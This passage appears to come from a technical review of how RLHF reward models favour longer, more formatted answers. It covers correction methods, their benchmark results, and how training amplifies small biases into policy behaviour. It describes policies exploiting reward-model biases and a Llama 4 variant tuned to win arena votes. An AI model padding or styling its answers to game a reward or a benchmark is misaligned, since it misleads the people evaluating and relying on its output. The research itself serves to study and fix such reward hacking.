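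Even with the added pairs, a reward model could learn to check the topic first and then prefer the longer of two relevant answers, a preference the original pairs reinforce. In practice, the preference for length became much weaker. The answers picked as the best of 64 averaged 2,992 characters with the ordinary reward model and 1,770 with RRM. Liu, Miao and colleagues later used a procedure based on RRM to retrain five existing reward models, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 4.2 points on average.

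### A separate score for length

Two older methods let part of the network learn the length bias during training, then discard that part. In Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, the reward model consists of two "experts", a main network with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. Training combines their outputs:

$$\hat{r} = \text{softmax}\left(\log r_{\text{main}} + \log r_{\text{small}}\right)$$

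Adding the logarithms of the two experts' outputs is the same as multiplying the outputs, so the method is called a product of experts. Shen and colleagues add random noise to the small expert's input, which obscures the words but leaves their number unchanged, so length is one of the few things the small expert can still learn. If it can predict a choice from length, the main expert has little left to learn from that pair. When the shorter answer wins, the main expert has to learn from something other than length.

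Only the main expert supplies the reward when the policy is trained. On 4,000 answers, its scores were spread more evenly across lengths than those of an ordinary reward model. The small expert requires little extra computation, but nothing restricts it to learning about length. It could also learn a legitimate signal that survives the noise, which would weaken the training pressure on the main expert to learn it.

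ODIN makes the split explicit by giving one network two outputs, which add up to the reward during training:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

ODIN adds terms to the loss that push its length output to follow length and its quality output to be uncorrelated with length. Developers then use only the quality output. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained policies, answers averaged 1,559 characters with ODIN and 2,416 with an ordinary reward model. However, a quality score that can't correlate with length can't give full credit for detail if better answers tend to be longer. In the WebGPT experiment by Bu and colleagues, ODIN's additional errors were on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer.

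### Subtracting what length predicts

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can adjust its scores instead. The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed amount, often 0.001 points, for every character in an answer. But reward models use different scales, so the same deduction can be large for one model and negligible for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the deduction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

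$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\text{length}(x))$$

The correction has three steps:

1. Score a large collection of answers and record their lengths.
2. Fit a smooth curve of reward against length. At each length, the curve depends mainly on answers of similar length.
3. Subtract the curve's value from each answer's reward.

Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and a reward of 3.0, while answer B has 800 characters and a reward of 2.6. If the curve predicts a reward of 2.5 at 2,000 characters and 1.8 at 800, A should lead by 0.7 based on length alone. A leads by only 0.4, so B scores 0.3 higher after the correction.

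Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the method raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fixed deduction. Individual results ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of nine. Huang and colleagues also applied the procedure to formatting, replacing length with a count of headings, lists and bold passages, and the average gain was 1.9 points.

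The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, which is doubtful for scientific explanations. If longer answers are better, the curve includes their extra quality and the correction subtracts it. Huang and colleagues provide a constant for removing only part of the curve, but to set it, the developer has to know how much of the curve is bias.

The correction can also overshoot when that assumption holds. RM-Bench includes each right and wrong answer in the same three styles, so longer answers are no more likely to be right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports the effect of Huang's correction on the reward model FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs, where the right answer does. The corrected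 model penalised the elaborate answers it had previously favoured.

One possible reason is that the curve combines answers to different prompts. For example, a reward model that ignores length might give 5 points to two answers to an easy question, with 100 and 120 words, and 2 points to two answers to a hard question, with 200 and 220 words. A straight line fitted to these four scores falls by about 0.03 points per word. Subtracting that line from the scores creates a length bias, putting the longer answer to each question almost 0.6 points ahead of the shorter one.

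Fein and colleagues found this kind of problem when they applied Huang's correction to their five reward models. With all the AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K's mathematics questions, the correction instead pushed the four newer models towards longer answers. Best-of-N selection compares answers to one prompt, so a low pooled correlation is weak evidence that length no longer affects which answer is selected.

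### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues make their own correction inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the network represents the answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. The correction uses the triplets described earlier, in which the same correct GSM8K solution appears in a concise and a verbose version. The researchers average *h* over the verbose solutions and over the concise ones, then subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction *p* that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

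$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This operation is called null-space projection. For example, suppose two numbers represent each solution, and the verbose solutions average (4, 5) and the concise ones (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its norm, 5, gives *p* = (0.6, 0.8). Let the reward be the first number plus half the second.

| | Concise solution | Verbose solution |
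|---|---|---|
| *h* | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Reward before | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| *p* · *h* | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 | 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 |
| Part to remove | (1.2, 1.6) | (4.2, 5.6) |
| *h*_new | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Reward after | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two solutions differed only along *p*, so they now receive the same reward. If correct and incorrect solutions differed partly along *p*, the projection would remove that part of the difference too.

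The next table shows each result before and after the projection. The correlations are between reward and length, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Reward model | Length correlation, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Best-of-64 accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 / 0.067 | 26.4 / 24.2 | 32.8 / 36.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 / 0.305 | 89.4 / 89.5 | 68.3 / 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 / 0.496 | 69.8 / 69.0 | 65.8 / 65.7 |
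| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 / 0.305 | 85.4 / 85.4 | 71.9 / 71.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 / 0.441 | 79.8 / 77.9 | 71.5 / 71.3 |
| Average | | 70.1 / 69.3 | 62.1 / 62.8 |

The projection nearly eliminated the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length. The correlation rose for the other four models, though only the AllenAI model's increase is clearly larger than chance. These four models had penalised verbose mathematics, so removing the verbosity direction raised their scores for long answers, including the ordinary long answers that they already scored higher.

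Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrected models are no worse than the originals, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points, which might matter to a developer.

The rise in best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.1% to 62.8%, comes almost entirely from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less, probably because length had hardly affected their scores for ordinary GSM8K solutions. DeBERTa still judged mathematics poorly. Without the length cue, its accuracy on the verbose triplets fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as on the concise ones and no better than guessing.

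A direction found in one kind of text may not work for another. For the AlpacaEval test, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 other prompts. Removing it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. But long answers in ordinary chat often contain more information than short ones, so this direction may represent useful detail as well as padding.

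Some biases do not lie along a single direction. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove sycophancy, but the projection often made the reward models less likely to agree with users, whether the users were right or wrong.

### Four methods from 2026

SteerRM, CIRM, BiasReducer and patterning are also meant to remove a bias without collecting new human preferences. They differ in what they change and in what a developer needs in order to use them.

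*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then removed the markup. Sun and colleagues selected ten features that were consistently more active in the Markdown versions and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. They found most of the format features in the reward model's early layers.

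*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes CIRM, a method that identifies individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with a countable feature such as length, then fixes them at their median values. The edits affect less than 2% of the neurons.

BiasReducer changes only the weights *w* that turn the final internal state into a score. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, Liu, Miao and colleagues find a direction *C* in the internal state that varies with it, and then reduce the part of *w* along that direction:

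$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} \, C$$

With λ = 1, this formula gives the same scores as Fein's projection with the same direction. In the two-number example, it changes *w* from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3), which again gives both solutions a reward of 0.5. BiasReducer differs in choosing λ separately for each attribute, while limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, it then selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without needing labels for the new answers.

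The remaining method, patterning, gives each training pair a new weight and then retrains the reward model. To find the weights, Wang, Donoway and Murfet sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair is

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi, \; \ell_{\text{pair}} - L\right]$$

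where ℓ_pair is the loss on that training pair and *L* is the average training loss. If versions that do well on the pair also tend to do well on hard questions, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on hard questions. The researchers then solve for the weights that should make the reward model better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones.

| Method | What it needs | Biases in the tests |
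|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | A sparse autoencoder for the same base model, 500 answers with and without Markdown | Markdown, with a small test on politeness |
| CIRM | 500 labelled comparisons | Length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks, bold type |
| BiasReducer | A preference dataset, rewritten answers for each attribute, unlabelled answers from the new dataset | Elaborate style, and the biases in JudgeBiasBench |
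| Patterning | The original training data, a labelled benchmark, retraining | Length and Markdown together |

SteerRM takes little compute if someone has already published a suitable autoencoder, but that requirement limits it to certain base models. Patterning takes the most compute, although the weights computed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also worked for the 2-billion and 27-billion versions.

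SteerRM, CIRM and patterning have RM-Bench results at all three levels of difficulty. The table also includes the two score corrections that the CIRM paper tested on FsfairX. The last column gives easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, which would be about zero for a reward model that ignored style.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 39 |
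| FsfairX, fixed deduction per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 23 |
| FsfairX, Huang's correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 40 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrected | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 42 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17 |
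| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29 |

A preference for elaborate answers inflates easy accuracy, so a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse. Normal accuracy better shows whether the model can still recognise errors, and none of these corrections changed it by more than two points. On FsfairX, CIRM didn't shrink the gap between easy and hard accuracy at all, so it left the preference for style in place. On another reward model, GRM, it shrank the gap only from 41 to 39 points. Even so, the CIRM paper presents the method's stable easy accuracy as an advantage over other methods.

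The fixed deduction narrowed FsfairX's gap about as much as SteerRM narrowed Skywork's, and it also raised normal accuracy. It requires only a character count. A deduction of 0.001 suits FsfairX, but it had no effect or made rankings worse on some of the other reward models Huang and colleagues tested.

Patterning produced the largest improvement in hard accuracy without reversing the preference, but its targets came from RM-Bench, the same benchmark used to test it. On RewardBench 2, a more independent check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets. The version with 15 targets, which treats each subject separately, did better on RM-Bench overall, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

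Sun and colleagues claim that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, because accuracy fell to near chance when they edited the network's internal state directly. In that test, they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from every answer, including answers without Markdown. Fein's projection removes a different amount from each answer, depending on how far the answer lies along the direction. Their result therefore doesn't show that projection would fail.

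The SteerRM features also don't transfer well between reward models that share a base model. When Sun and colleagues applied features from Skywork's model to Tulu, hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Tulu may use the same features to judge clarity or structure.

The table omits BiasReducer because its RM-Bench tests used only the hard pairs. The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on those pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of Arena votes for less elaborate answers, where average accuracy rose from 33% to 51%. Both tests favour any correction that penalises elaborate answers, so they can show that a preference for style has weakened but can't detect overcorrection. For example, a program that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict.

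### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The remaining correction applies to evaluation. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers their answers to a baseline model's. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, the benchmark's developers added a logistic regression, much as LMSYS did with style control. In outline, it is

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \, d + \psi_x\right)$$

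where θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, *d* is the scaled difference in length between the two answers, φ is the effect of length, and ψ_x allows for how difficult prompt *x* is. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability when *d* is zero. If θ is 0.1, φ*d* is 0.6 and the prompt has no effect, the ordinary win rate is σ(0.7), or 67%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(0.1), or 52%.

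Length control makes it harder to raise a score by writing more. Huang and colleagues measure this as gameability, the normalised variation in a model's win rate when it is told to give concise, ordinary or verbose answers. Length control reduces gameability from 27.9% to 11.0%.

Adjusting for length also improves agreement with human rankings. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of February 2024 rose from 0.927 to 0.975. With the ranking of August 2024, which covers more models, it rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so this agreement can't show that the adjusted scores are free of length bias. But the increase suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than the voters did. Using an August ranking that was itself adjusted for length, Huang and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969.

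The regression ranks systems, and developers can't easily use it to correct the reward for a single answer, because it requires data on which model wrote the answer and which prompt it belongs to, as well as many comparisons to estimate the effects. As with Arena's style control, the length term can't separate padding from useful detail.

Whether a correction looks successful can depend on whether it is judged by ordinary or length-controlled win rates. The table shows results for policies trained on pairs of answers ranked by different reward models. The Gemma results come from Liu, Xiong and colleagues, and the Llama results come from the CIRM paper.

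| Policy | Reward model | Characters per answer | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM, uncorrected | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM, fixed deduction | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM, Huang's correction | 2,119 | 47.6% | 39.8% |
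| Llama 3 8B | GRM, CIRM | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |

ODIN and the fixed deduction made answers much shorter. Their ordinary win rates fell, but their length-controlled win rates rose. The ordinary rates may have fallen because GPT-4 favored padding or because the answers lost useful content, and the win rates don't show which. The result for RRM is more convincing because both rates rose while the answers became shorter. Both rates also rose with CIRM, but the answers stayed about the same length, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers.

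## What optimisation does with a biased or corrected reward

A test such as RM-Bench measures how a reward model scores existing answers. Training pushes a policy to write whatever the reward model scores highly, which can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a consistent pattern in the policy's answers. Training can also reveal harm from a correction that looked successful on the test.

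### Why a small bias grows

Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that perfectly balances the two parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

As before, π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the drift penalty. *Z* makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of *r*/β. For two answers to the same prompt, *Z* cancels out:

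$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose formatting adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.05. The exponent is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, and *e*⁴ is about 55. Training therefore multiplies the probability of a formatted answer, relative to a plain answer of the same quality, by about 55. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means labellers would choose the formatted answer only 55% of the time.

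The next table shows the effect on a starting model that formats one answer in ten, if nothing else affects the reward.

| β | Formatted answers become more favoured by | Share of answers formatted after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 times | over 99.9% |

The scale of the reward matters as much as β, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Doubling would raise the factor of 55 to about 3,000. The original and doubled scores would rank every pair of answers identically, so a test of ranking accuracy would give the same result for both.

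The formula amplifies a preference for accuracy in the same way. If a correct answer earns an extra 0.3, training favours correct, formatted answers most, and the format bias may do little harm beyond adding some unnecessary bullet points. The bias does more harm when the policy can easily add a list but can't easily get the answer right. With β at 0.05, training would favour a plain correct answer over a formatted wrong one by a factor of about 400 without the bias, but only 7 with it.

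These figures describe perfect optimisation, and real training usually stops earlier.

### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came with longer answers. They trained policies based on Llama 7B, a small language model from Meta, on three preference datasets: WebGPT, Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

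They sorted the answers from before and after training by length into groups 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward within each group. Suppose short answers average 1 point and long ones 2. If training raises both averages by 0.1 and also raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7-point gain, or 14%, comes from higher rewards at the same length, and the rest comes from the shift to longer answers.

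| Dataset | Mean tokens, before / after | Total reward gain | Share of gain at equal length | Same share with a stronger drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 / 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 / 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain in reward came from the shift to longer answers. That figure is uncertain because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so few length groups contained answers from both. In the run with a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the shift still accounted for about 85% of a much smaller gain. Neither figure separates padding from useful detail.

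Stack is the closest of the three to scientific answers and depended least on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical questions may rely more on other features, but also that Stack answers had little room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's. For the last column, they did no training and used the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

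| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 prompts per dataset, chance could easily explain the differences between the first two columns. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results, because on RLCD the answers from the length-only reward did better than the longest-of-eight answers despite being shorter (an average of 98 tokens against 117). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed that penalty, the length-only win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

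These results apply to small models and reward models from 2023. Several newer reward models show little correlation between length and score among answers to the same question, so length probably accounts for less of their reward. But answers still nearly tripled in length during training with the medical rubrics described earlier.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. After users questioned the high score, LMArena published more than 2,000 votes in April 2025 and explained that the version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes both statements.

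The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that, in the published votes, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena then added Meta's public release. According to AiNews, this release ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The case shows that a developer can tune a model for a voting site and get a much higher rank than the public version. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from style, because the two versions may also differ in other ways. Meta described the experimental version as optimised for conversation, which doesn't reveal whether a reward model was involved. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also describes the effect of the customisation as unclear, and notes that LMArena's rules did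 not specifically forbid customised versions.

Arena's later regression is better evidence about style, because the experimental version fell in the ranking once the regression included tone and emojis. But we can't tell from the votes whether its answers were any better.

### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a developer subtracts points for length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The training method was GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified reward was

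$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \, \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, with β at 0.02.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
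| Accuracy on MMLU | Unchanged | Unchanged |

TriviaQA contains factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The fourth row is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the stated confidence is uninformative.

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and its free-form answers became less accurate. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at the starting model's level, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this, although students asking science questions need accurate free-form answers.

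Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A correction reduces the reward for one surface feature, and training moves the policy towards another. They point to a precedent in image classifiers, where suppressing one shortcut can make the classifier rely more on the next. Here the shift probably happens through hedging, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" uses tokens and reward models tend to score it lower, so the length penalty adds to the incentive to drop it.

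The experiment doesn't establish that the reward model caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may have less room for caveats and for working towards the right fact, however the reward model scores confidence. Training a policy with a length target and no reward model would help separate the two explanations. If its confidence rose and its accuracy fell as much as in the experiment, brevity would be enough to explain the result.

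Lamparth and colleagues also used heavy penalties, 10 or 20 times the fixed deduction described in the previous section. That deduction was 0.001 points per character, or about 0.4 points per 100 tokens at roughly four characters per token. The comparison is rough because reward models use different scales, but a milder penalty might do less damage. The result also comes from one small policy and one reward model.

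Other features may be tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

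### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on the trained policy. They compare this policy with one trained on the uncorrected reward to see whether true quality has changed and whether any surface feature other than the target has shifted.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
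| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They class the GRPO result as harmful substitution. That label assumes confidence has no bearing on quality, which is debatable because the policy's confidence partly tracked whether it was right. If confidence is relevant to quality, the same result is an overcorrection, though the answers became less accurate either way.

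Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't identify the outcome of optimisation. For example, three developers might use the same reward model, which gives long answers an extra 0.2 points and otherwise treats all answers alike. They apply the same correction, which removes the 0.2 points, and check it on the same test set. All three get identical results, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

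Their starting models differ, however. Each model writes long and short answers equally often, but what goes with length varies:

| Starting model | Accuracy, short / long | Answers that hedge, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 60% | 20% / 20% |
| B | 60% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| C | 60% / 80% | 10% / 50% |

With β at 0.05, the uncorrected reward would train each model to write long answers 98% of the time, while the corrected reward leaves that share at 50%. The last table compares the resulting policies.

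| Starting model | Accuracy, uncorrected / corrected | Hedging, uncorrected / corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% / 70% | 20% / 20% | Success |
| B | 80% / 70% | 20% / 20% | Overcorrection |
| C | 80% / 70% | 49% / 30% | Harmful substitution |

Model A rambles when it writes more, so it benefits from the correction. Model B uses the extra length for working, and model C for both working and caveats. No score from the shared test set can distinguish these cases, because the test answers and the reward model are the same in all three. The actual proof uses continuous features and includes a fourth starting model for contaminated success, but it works the same way.

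The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Test scores can still be useful evidence, since RM-Bench scores correlated moderately with policy results in the small comparison described earlier. The proof also requires the test answers to differ from those the starting model writes. A developer who tested model B's own answers would notice that the long ones were more accurate and could use the formula for the best policy to predict the loss. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this option, but warn that it becomes unreliable when training produces answers the starting model rarely writes.

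The problem also occurs in experiments. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in their training data, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell by similar amounts on Stack (70% to 61.9%) and RLCD (80% to 73.1%), but the resulting policies performed very differently. On Stack, LLM judges preferred the new policy's answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time, although the new policy's answers averaged only 148 tokens against 257. On RLCD, the judges preferred them only 44% of the time.

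Lamparth and colleagues also cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy when used for training.

### Testing the trained policy

To test a correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and corrected rewards either to train policies or to select answers by best-of-N, then comparing the quality of the resulting answers and features that the correction didn't target. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more starting models from different families.

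They also recommend reporting the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because changing the scale alters the policy even when every ranking stays the same. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength, for example, would suggest that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed useful information about quality.

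Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang's length correction to five reward models and selected answers by best-of-N, with mixed results. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. The correction had reduced the pooled correlation between length and reward almost to zero, so checking only that correlation would have missed these declines.

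A second proof shows that testing the policies is sufficient to identify the outcome. It is less informative than the first because it assumes that the developer already has the two things that define the outcomes: the true quality of the answers and a complete list of the surface features. In practice, expert marking of scientific answers is expensive, and an LLM judge may share the reward model's biases. The list of features will never be complete, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

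### Thirty published corrections

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed meets this standard for a clean success. The table groups them by the evidence on quality.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the trained or selected answers, but the work didn't report the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of quality in the trained or selected answers | 13 |

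None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which is the feature that shifted in the GRPO experiment.

The survey shows a gap in testing, but not that most corrections fail. Twelve works found improvements, and some of their corrections may be clean successes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that even harmful substitution remains possible in these cases. By their definitions, a real rise in quality would rule out harmful substitution, so their argument depends on doubting how the works measured quality. That doubt is reasonable where the works used an LLM judge that favours certain styles.

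The same doubt applies to the five failures. One comes from Singhal and colleagues, who used LLM judges to measure win rates. The balanced policy that lost on RLCD also wrote slightly shorter answers than the ordinary one, so a length bias in the judges could explain part of its loss. For two others, the corrections by Huang and by Fein, the evidence of a fall comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Fein is also an author of that survey, so the team reported a fall for its own method, though the method still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

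The standard for a clean success is also strict, because any shift in another surface feature, even a welcome one such as less sycophancy, counts against a correction. Measuring more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent features, each tested at the usual 5% level, a correction that shifted none of them would still appear to shift at least one 14% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer substitutions.
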